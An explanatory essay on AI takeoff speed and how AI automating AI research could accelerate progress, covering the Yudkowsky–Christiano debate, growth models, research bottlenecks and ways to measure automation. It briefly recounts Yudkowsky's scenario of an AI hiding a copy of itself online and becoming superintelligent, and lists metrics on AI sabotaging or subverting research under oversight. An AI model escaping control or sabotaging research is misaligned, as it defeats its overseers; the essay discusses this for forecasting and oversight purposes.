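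Christiano replied that if a world-ending AI can come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also come out of nowhere, and they do not. Yudkowsky blamed regulation for much of this. Christiano also thinks that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field, people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

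One objection to Byrnes's scenario is that somebody would already have found such a powerful paradigm. He concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat are weak comparisons for AI, because no industry was spending billions of dollars a year in search of them. Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison, and nuclear weapons were also among the ten events behind the largest jumps in AI Impacts' study. Because such breakthroughs are rare but do happen, Byrnes's scenario is possible but has a low starting probability.

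Another objection quoted on the wiki page is that a project cannot specialise in "intelligence" or "learning". It has to become better at thousands of particular kinds of thinking, and a small project doesn't have the people for that. Language models have weakened this objection, since one general training method made them competent at many tasks. But that method took vast amounts of data and computing power, which a team in a basement would not have. Byrnes's argument therefore requires the new paradigm to need far less of both. The human brain shows that this is physically possible, though not that a small group could work out how to do it.

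Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a related point in a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Christiano. He supposed that an algorithm within reach could do science about as well as people without much computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and the usual small effects of past innovations cannot change it. Those effects are still evidence about how likely it is, because if easily reached algorithms of this power were common in other fields, history should contain more sudden breakthroughs than it does.

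*New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates when another paradigm might arrive, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. In its simplest form, if the last comparable advance came t years ago, the chance that the next one comes within x years is x/(t + x). The chance is therefore 25% after a third of t years and 50% after t years. The piece gives a 25% chance of an advance as exciting as language models within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within five. The method is very crude, and it estimates only when the new paradigm will arrive. A paradigm that arrived in three years could take ten more to overtake language models.

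A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues for a slower takeoff than Byrnes expects, lasting perhaps six months to a few years. The argument doesn't depend much on whether language models can become superintelligent. The clearest evidence against Byrnes would be language models taking over most of AI research. A different paradigm might still replace them, but they would probably have helped to find it.

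### Expensive AI that finds a cheaper method

A participant in the 2024 LessWrong discussion described how a company could run its best models at great expense, let them reason for a long time, and use them to help discover a new paradigm several orders of magnitude more efficient. Self-improvement would then go much faster because each round would cost much less.

Another participant argued that even a fixed hundredfold gain in efficiency would be a huge step. If performance depends on the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by the same amount, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency equals two such increases. If effective compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, a rate Davidson expected a takeoff to exceed, the discovery would deliver nearly three years of progress at once.

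In this scenario, AI does help with AI research before the takeoff, but perhaps only briefly and with a single discovery. For example, a laboratory's models might spend six weeks searching for a better way to train AI and then find one. The staff would have had six weeks to learn how those models behave while doing research, and the system they build next may work so differently that much of this experience is useless. The predictions that AI would help first and that people would get little practice would both be right. AI's help would have been necessary for the takeoff if, for example, finding the method took more attempts than any human team could make.

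By 2026, AI was already doing major parts of the research at leading developers, so a takeoff at one of them would follow a lot of ordinary help from AI, even if one AI discovery then mattered more than all the rest of that help. A takeoff could still happen with almost no earlier help if it began at another group that made little use of AI.

### What early proponents predicted

Yudkowsky's 2021 illustration of a fast takeoff is close to this mixed case. In it, DeepMind uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it is "tentatively helping to build smaller AIs". The next generation works on itself and improves substantially, its developers give it ten times as much computing power, and it builds something much more general. That system hides a copy of itself on the internet, and the copy becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility and that his view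 did not depend on it. But the illustration shows that the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff did not think AI had to be useless for AI research beforehand.

His earlier statements were mostly about what happens later. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, as Astral Codex Ten recounts it, he argued that once researchers were building human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own abilities would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting. This claim concerns AI that is already human-like and leaves open how useful weaker systems would be. The basement story omits earlier AI but doesn't rule out that it would be useful.

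In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky guaranteed that people would be able to look back on any fast takeoff and find "earlier systems which presaged the final system". Asked what AI might do within ten years without becoming general, he mentioned self-driving cars, much better coding assistants, and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry. He also granted that a company might earn a lot of money from superhuman translation six months before the end, but replied, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

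The sceptic in the 2024 exchange was therefore right that proponents had not claimed earlier systems would be useless. But besides thinking that useful AI would not change the outcome, Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual trend until the end. When Christiano described companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and trillions on AI as a whole, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. To him, AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. He would not have been surprised by a powerful prototype whose predecessors had automated little AI research, either because they "weren't useful for that" or because big companies hadn't adopted them.

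In that last remark, Yudkowsky was saying that a takeoff could happen without much automation of research, not predicting that the automation would never come first. His doubts about investment on that scale were a firmer forecast. The other participant in the 2024 exchange had a point about how differently things had turned out, but mainly on investment and on the picture of a small team in a basement.

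The views of Yudkowsky's colleagues are harder to establish. A commenter on *What about the "Task AGI" and "pivotal act" stuff?* remembers MIRI staff insisting that only general AI could carry out a pivotal act, meaning a single action, such as destroying the world's AI chips, that stops anyone from building dangerous AI. This is one person's memory, but it matches what Yudkowsky wrote. On this view, weaker AI could be useful without being able to carry out a pivotal act.

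Christiano complained in 2021 that he could not tell what Yudkowsky's view ruled out before the world ended. They struggled to agree on a bet because both expected fairly steady progress for some time. Yudkowsky would, however, be happy to say that it sounded much more like Christiano's forecast was coming true if the world economy grew by 10% in a year, clearly because AI had become so widespread.

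## How partial automation of research speeds up progress

When AI does part of a research project much faster than people could, the whole project speeds up by less, because people still have to do the rest. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it, and the same formula works for research. Let f be the share of the work that AI does, counted by how long people used to spend on it, and let s be how many times faster AI does that share. If the project used to take one year, people's part now takes 1 − f years and AI's part takes f/s years. The project therefore runs

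1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast as before.

The table applies this to a hypothetical research cycle that takes people 12 months. The AI works ten times as fast, except in the last column, where it works instantly.

| Share of the work AI does (f) | Speed-up | Length of the cycle | Speed-up if AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 months | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 months | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 1.7 months | 20 |
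| 1 | 10 | 1.2 months | no limit |

AI that does half of the work can at most double the speed of the cycle. If it worked 1,000 times as fast as people instead of ten times, the cycle would shrink only from 6.6 months to 6.0. Automating more of the work helps much more than making the AI faster. At f = 0.95, humans do a twentieth of the original work, but if AI is ten times as fast as they are, their part takes up about a third of the shortened cycle.

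The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. If they can work at the same time, the cycle lasts only as long as the slower part. At f = 0.8, people's part would take 2.4 months and AI's about one month, so the cycle would run 5 times as fast instead of 3.6 times. The limits in the last column would stay the same.

How much warning a laboratory gets before AI takes over its research depends on how f rises. Suppose each cycle produces the AI for the next one, and AI now does 20% of the work, so the current cycle takes 9.8 months. If the next systems do 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the cycles before full automation take 9.8, 7.7, 5.5 and 3.4 months, or about 26 months in total. If the current cycle instead produces an AI that can do everything, full automation arrives after 9.8 months. In both cases research goes from 1.2 times to ten times the speed of people working alone, but in the gradual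 case the staff first get to work with three systems of intermediate ability.

Even the gradual case gives less warning than one might expect, because the cycles get shorter as AI does more. Research exceeds twice its original speed only in the last nine months before full automation. The next stage, from full automation to superintelligence, may be faster still. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* thinks Davidson's model strongly suggests that this stage would probably take only weeks.

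### Tasks and experiments that hold research back

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of tasks, but a laboratory could do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Researchers who choose their experiments carefully because each one takes a week to program might try 50 variants once programming takes almost no time, and rely less on their own judgement. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 or above, no single task can limit total output.

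Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the ceiling for values in between. With unlimited AI labour on a share f of the tasks, research output can rise to at most

1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people would produce alone. At σ = 0 this is the same as the last column of the table. Tadepalli's preferred value is 0.61, which he takes from a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. If AI does 80% of the tasks, the ceiling is then about 62 instead of 5.

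Research gets close to that ceiling only with an enormous amount of AI labour. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory whose AI supplies ten times as much labour as its human staff would produce about ten times as much research as the staff alone, and one whose AI supplies 1,000 times as much labour would produce about 52 times as much. The hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output only about fivefold because the tasks people do increasingly limit it.

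The choice of σ can therefore decide whether partial automation looks explosive. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a threshold of only 13% task automation for explosive growth, but this figure assumes that slow human tasks cannot hold back output. The article describes such bottlenecks as important, but says AI could overcome the drag if it took over new tasks fast enough.

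Experiments are a different kind of bottleneck, because they use chips as well as labour. Suppose that in the 12-month cycle people spend four months thinking and programming, and eight months waiting for experiments to run. AI that did all the thinking and programming ten times as fast would shorten the cycle to 8.4 months, making research only about 1.4 times as fast. To go much faster, the laboratory would need more chips or a way to learn more from each experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and 10% into the final training of its models.

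It is an open question whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer it with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates, from two versions of a model, range from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

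Chan and colleagues explain that how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips depends heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion from software alone is impossible. Better algorithms alone would not solve this problem. They would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, but also train a more powerful model, and the experiments would have to grow to match. If small experiments are good guides to what works in large models, AI researchers could achieve much more with the same chips. Developers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might help them do it better.

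To learn more, laboratories could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Some steps also take a long time however many chips and researchers a laboratory has. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more. If three months of the 12-month cycle went to a training run that nobody could shorten, the cycle could become at most four times as fast. A laboratory might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding more efficient ways to train, but nobody knows how much time these methods can save.

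### A threshold for acceleration

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up at one moment. To see whether the speed-up will keep growing, researchers use a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R^λ

Here S is software efficiency, how much useful work a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power, and R is research input, the combined work of people and AI. The exponent λ measures how much adding more researchers at once helps. It is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts a lot of repetition and waste, increasing as laboratories put more AI agents and chips to work on the same problem. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns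 to research.

The growth rate of S is dS/dt divided by S, which equals R^λ / S^β. If R stays the same, this rate falls as S rises, because the easy improvements have already been made. In this model, a fixed number of people working without AI cannot make progress accelerate.

Now suppose that better AI adds to research input while the number of people and chips stays fixed. One simple way to write this is R = S^ε, where ε is the percentage by which research input rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. The growth rate becomes S^(λε−β). It rises with S only if λε is greater than β, or in other words if

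ε > 1/r

For progress to accelerate when r is 1.2, ε has to be above 0.83, which means each doubling of software efficiency must increase total research input by at least 78%. If r is 2, ε has to be above only 0.5, and an increase of 41% is enough. The same contribution from AI, such as an ε of 0.7, can therefore be enough for acceleration if r is 2 but too small if r is 1.2. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next three doublings take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months if r is 2, and 13.2, 14.4 and 15.8 months if r is 1.2.

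This gives one exact meaning to "enough AI involvement". ε is 0 without any help from AI and rises to 1 with full automation, because doubling efficiency then lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With full automation, the condition becomes r > 1, the form most papers use.

Between those extremes, ε can differ a lot from the share of the work that AI does. In the Amdahl example, where people and AI take turns, ε equals AI's share of the cycle's time if AI's speed rises in proportion to S, because making AI faster shortens only AI's part of the cycle. If AI does 80% of the work, ε is 0.8 when AI works at human speed, 0.29 at ten times human speed, and 0.04 at 100 times human speed. With r = 2, progress would accelerate until AI worked four times as fast as people and then slow down, unless AI took over more of the tasks.

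Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and show that it can happen with algorithms as well as tasks. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process ten times cheaper, training becomes only 1.8 times cheaper. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as efficient.

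The threshold doesn't settle whether AI must help with research before a fast takeoff. The model requires a large contribution from AI once progress is accelerating, but ε could in principle go from 0 to 1 with a single new system, as in the sudden case above. The model also assumes that efficiency improves smoothly, so it cannot represent the discovery of a missing insight that makes AI far more capable overnight.

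The model also leaves out data, training time and the chips needed for experiments, unless somebody builds them into R. It treats r as constant, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. It also ignores the revenue from better AI, which can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this revenue loop could sustain an acceleration even where the research loop is too weak by itself, though they expect the revenue loop to be slower.

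### How fast progress could become

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. These are all above 1, so the model predicts acceleration after full automation. But the estimates are very uncertain. The ranges that Ho and Whitfill considered 90% likely reach as low as 0.38 and as high as 3.2, and only one of the three lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, which may be a poor guide to how much work was done.

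Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true r could be higher or lower than this. The estimates come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have needed more chips. If so, r would be lower for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make the true r higher.

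To estimate how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the three sets of estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because training efficiency was recently doubling about that fast. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would become ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months.

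A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. This is an odd assumption, because Ord and Tadepalli both describe λ as at most 1, since researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. If r is 1.2 instead, the acceleration takes about three years, and software must first become a million times as efficient. Progress could well hit some limit before then, so a laboratory could pass the threshold and still not have a fast takeoff.

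These calculations start from today's pace and leave out any sudden increase in research labour when full automation arrives, which could be huge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) per day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues consider anything from 2 million to 200 million plausible. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Those researchers would also have to share the chips available for experiments, so research might speed up far less than you might expect from their number.

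If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, the model eventually reaches infinite efficiency on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He shows that the prediction depends on the exact form of the equation. If A is AI's capability, and it grows according to dA/dt = A log A instead of a power of A, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Starting from 10, A would reach about 520 after one unit of time and about 24 million after two, but it would still be finite at any later date. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ/β is.)

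Ord also considers the generation time, his term for how long it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. He shows that capability cannot become infinite at a definite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation needed at least three months of training, there could be no more than four generations a year. This would rule out the most extreme growth, but a takeoff could still be very fast. If each of the four generations were ten times as capable as the last, AI would become 10,000 times as capable in a year.

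### Whether AI research is near the threshold

Ord observes that these models mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because S measures how efficiently AI can work, not how intelligent it is. He sees them as a lower bound on what might happen after full automation, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli thinks the distinction matters even more before full automation. By the logic of the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

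Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the pace. If only efficiency improves, a laboratory can run more AI researchers, but they end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

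For each kind of progress, he calculates a ratio that must be above 1. For efficiency, the ratio is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff. His central estimates are that efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07 when he measures both on a logarithmic scale.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half of the time. He uses METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work is made up of short tasks and how much of long ones. He concludes that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people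 could do before. The resulting ratio is 3.45. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, his figures would give about 1.35, which is still above 1. But he has to assume that real AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests.

Tadepalli then drew all his inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. In 80% of the draws, efficiency was the slower of the two.

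The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and the estimates Tadepalli combined range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest comes from a study that retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If software progress works this way, a laboratory that cannot get more chips may improve very slowly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers instead looked for algorithms suited to large scales because they knew more chips were coming, which would be less of an obstacle to fast progress.

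Tadepalli's model also omits the chips needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But it may also make an explosion look harder, because it treats superhuman skill at choosing what to research as only a gain in efficiency.

Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if past trends continued. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI is already useful enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the product must be above 1:

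1. The return to research, which is r. They set it at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research input also roughly tripled.
2. The increase in research input when AI becomes more capable. They had almost no direct evidence for this.
3. The increase in capability when algorithms become more efficient. They set this at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

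The second number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below 15% even though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

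Multiplying the second and third numbers gives ε, which can be compared with the threshold from the growth model. A fourfold gain over 16 points makes ε about 0.56, which is too low if r is 1 or 1.2 but high enough if r is 2. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With their other inputs unchanged, that would make r about 2.1, and research would need to become only about 7% more productive per point to reach the threshold. A fourfold gain, if real, would already exceed that.

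The calculation is therefore a weak guide to how close the threshold is. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the calculation call it "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find none of them overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a fast, long-lasting acceleration.

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but that model's own rough figures imply that doubling the loop's strength would be more than enough.

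The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because AI usually speeds up workers more than it speeds up research as a whole. In the earlier example, people spent four months of each 12-month cycle thinking and programming and eight months waiting for experiments. If AI makes people four times as fast at their part, the cycle shrinks to nine months, and research as a whole speeds up by only a third. If we put that figure into Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the loop comes out between eight and nine times too weak. Working backwards from Naam's range through the same calculation implies that AI made research as a whole about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points.

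Naam's estimate is therefore plausible if experiments take up much of the time and AI does little to shorten them. It is too pessimistic if AI also helps researchers choose better experiments, or if r is well above 1. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the article in his newsletter, says in his introduction that he is agnostic and that Naam's case rests on many assumptions. Smith also doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects soon even without an explosion.

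Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is probably getting stronger, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI found the AI worth running, but not how much faster its research became. If the strength of the loop doubled every year, even Naam's gap would close in about two to three and a half years. If the loop stopped getting stronger because people's tasks or experiments held research back, AI could keep making research faster without starting a runaway acceleration.

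## Ways to define significant AI involvement in research

Someone who calls AI's role in research "significant" may mean that researchers use it every day, or that AI models improve twice as fast because of it. The first can easily happen without the second. People in this debate use at least six tests of significance, often without saying which.

### Six tests and how they mislead

The weakest test is whether researchers use AI output at all. A laboratory passes if a language model completes a line of its code or writes some of the text used to train the next model (synthetic training data). By this test, AI has been involved since at least 2016, the date of Ord's earliest example of partial automation. The test doesn't distinguish an assistant that saves ten minutes a week from one that runs half of the experiments.

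Synthetic data is hard to classify. If a model generates a million practice problems and its successor becomes better at mathematics by training on them, AI has clearly contributed to the successor, but no researcher has worked any faster. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore excluded synthetic data when he forecast how much AI would speed up research labour. This makes sense for measuring labour, but it omits a potentially important way for AI to improve AI.

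A stricter test is the share of code AI writes or tasks it does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's figure that AI generates half of the company's new code. Anthropic instead rates tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it.

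AI's share of research depends on how one measures it. Suppose a project consists of nine routine scripts that take an hour each and one design problem that takes three working weeks. An AI that writes the scripts does 90% of the tasks but only about 7% of the work, measured by the time people used to spend. The list of tasks can also change. If people start spending their days checking what AI has written, and the laboratory counts checking as a new task, AI's share may fall even as it does more work.

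The worker speed-up is how many times more research work a person gets done with AI than without it. Greenblatt originally described his milestone as AI making up 90% of a company's useful workforce, adjusted for quality, and said this would be as good as having the human employees run ten times faster. A commenter objected that these did not seem equivalent, and Greenblatt agreed that he meant the second. They would be equivalent if AI's work simply added to people's work. But ten times as many workers usually achieve less than the original workers would at ten times the speed, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

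A worker speed-up also depends on which tasks are timed. When another commenter cited a study of the coding assistant Copilot to suggest that research was already going twice as fast, Greenblatt replied that the study's task looked cherry-picked as one where AI helps a lot. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that timing has also become harder because many developers now have AI agents work on several tasks at once. For example, a developer who used to finish a task in an hour might now finish four in two hours by running them side by side. Anyone timing a single task would conclude that AI had made her half as fast, although she gets twice as much done.

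The progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. This is the test most relevant to takeoff, but it is also hard to apply. If a laboratory's models start to improve twice as fast, the cause could be AI, more chips, better staff or a new training method. A change in the rate may also take many months to show up in the scores of successive models, and in a fast takeoff that could be most of the time available. The gap between this test and the previous one can be very large. In late 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model put their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, while the company's benchmark scores were growing only 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

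Another test is how much research would slow down if AI were removed. If researchers could return to their old methods overnight, the slowdown would match the progress speed-up from AI. But they would be out of practice and would have to work with code that none of them had read, so research might become slower than it was before AI. A removal test can therefore measure dependence more than contribution. For example, research would stop without electricity, but that does not mean electricity does all of the research.

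The last test is strategic effect, meaning whether AI's contribution changed what anyone could do or chose to do. This is close to the phrase "it will have mattered" from the 2024 exchange on LessWrong. A speed-up of 5% can pass the test if it lets one company finish ahead of another, while a much larger one might change little if every company gets it at the same time. The test also depends on what people believe. A false rumour that AI had doubled a rival's pace could persuade a company to cut its safety testing short, and AI would then have had a strategic effect without doing any research.

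### One laboratory, six results

Suppose each round of research at a laboratory used to take ten weeks. The staff worked for four weeks, spending half of that time on coding, and then waited six weeks for experiments. AI now writes 90% of the code and makes coding four times as fast. The staff's work now takes 2.5 weeks instead of four, and the whole round takes 8.5 weeks instead of ten.

A new model takes four rounds, so the laboratory finishes one in 34 weeks with AI instead of 40 without it. Its main rival needs 38 weeks, and whoever finishes first will win a contract that pays for a new data centre. If AI disappeared tomorrow, the next round would take 18 weeks, because the staff would first have to understand the code. Later rounds would take ten weeks again.

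| Test | Chosen standard for "significant" | Result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at all | Any use | AI writes code | Yes |
| Share | More than half of the code | 90% | Yes |
| Worker speed-up | At least twofold | 1.6 times | No |
| Progress speed-up | At least twofold | 1.18 times | No |
| Removal | Research slows to half its speed or less | From 8.5 weeks to 18, then 10 | At first, but not later |
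| Strategic effect | A different company gets the data centre | Four weeks ahead of the rival, not two behind | Yes |

Different standards would change some of these answers, so anyone who chose the test and the standard after seeing the figures could defend either conclusion.

The results also depend on more than how good the AI is. If the laboratory doubled its chips and this cut the wait for experiments to three weeks, a round would take seven weeks without AI and 5.5 weeks with it. AI's progress speed-up would rise from 1.18 to 1.27, although the AI was the same. The laboratory would also be improving its models 1.8 times as fast as it did before it had AI or the extra chips, and an outsider could easily attribute the whole increase to AI.

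### The challenge to name an exception

In 2024, sceptics were also challenged to name a research area whose best results will owe little to AI. The challenge is useful because it requires a prediction that could turn out wrong, but the answer depends almost entirely on how "owe" is defined.

Suppose a mathematician proves on paper that a new way of training neural networks will work better. An AI assistant found two of the articles she read and wrote the code that confirmed her result. If any use of AI is enough, her result counts, and the sceptic will probably lose in every area, because most researchers use AI for something. By the removal test, AI may have saved her two weeks on a year-long project, so the sceptic could reasonably claim to have won.

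The outcome would also prove less than either side might hope. If nobody can name an area, this shows that AI is widely used, but it may have made each area only 10% faster. If somebody can name one, its importance depends on whether other research has to wait for it. Other research might not have to wait for an unautomated part of AI theory, but all of it could be delayed if only humans decide which ideas deserve a large experiment.

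A sceptic might define significant involvement as choosing research ideas, since most benchmarks of AI research cover software engineering and neglect generating and ranking ideas. This definition is risky for the sceptic because AI systems may already have some of this ability. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts.

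A fairer version of the challenge would fix the areas and the meaning of "owe" in advance. For example, an independent panel could choose the ten best results in each area every year, and the researchers could estimate how much longer each would have taken without AI. A sceptic would win an area if the typical estimate was under 10%. This would still be weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, but both sides would be answering the same question.

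### What laboratories could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some measure how much AI contributes, and others measure whether people can still oversee the work.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; how AI alone, people alone and mixed teams compare; how often oversight catches an AI that has instructions to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; how much less computing power a given level of performance requires each year |
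| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Day-to-day operations | How researchers spend their time; how often AI's work has defects, by level of oversight; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| The organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power among activities; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do with or without human approval |

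Several of these measures correspond to the tests above. Comparing teams with and without AI is a small removal experiment. If AI working alone does as well as a team of people and AI, people no longer add much on those tasks. The yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance helps measure progress, and time-tracking software could show whether people now spend less time coding and more time checking. The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring strategic effect, but it covers only decisions inside the company.

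Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, because none of them is reliable by itself. Benchmarks measure what AI might do in a laboratory, which can differ from what it actually does there, and developers can accidentally train models on the answers. The spending metric can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. For example, if a company spends $1 billion on computing and $250 million on staff, computing makes up 80% of its research budget. If the price of computing doubles and nothing else changes, that share rises to 89%.

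Companies could start with headcount, computing use and spending, which are the easiest metrics to collect. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Combinations of metrics could be particularly useful. For example, if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased, a company would have good reason to worry even if its progress had not sped up.

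### From eight times the code to a worker speed-up

Companies have published more about code than about most of these metrics. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". With a few assumptions, one can estimate the worker speed-up this figure implies.

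Suppose that each line of code is as useful as before, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers used to spend half of their time on it. Let C be the amount of code they produce and N the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting them, with both equal to 1 before AI. A common economic formula for combining two kinds of work is

research output = C^0.5 × N^0.5

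Under this formula, people get the most done if they keep spending half their time on each kind of work, however fast coding becomes. N therefore stays at 1 while C rises to 8, and research output rises to √8, or about 2.8, times what it was.

That formula sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. Below 1, coding and other work are complements, like left and right shoes, and above 1 they are substitutes. To cover both cases, let u be how many times faster people code with AI, and V the worker speed-up. If people divide their time so as to get the most research done, then

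V = (0.5 × u^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

C = u^σ × V^(1−σ)

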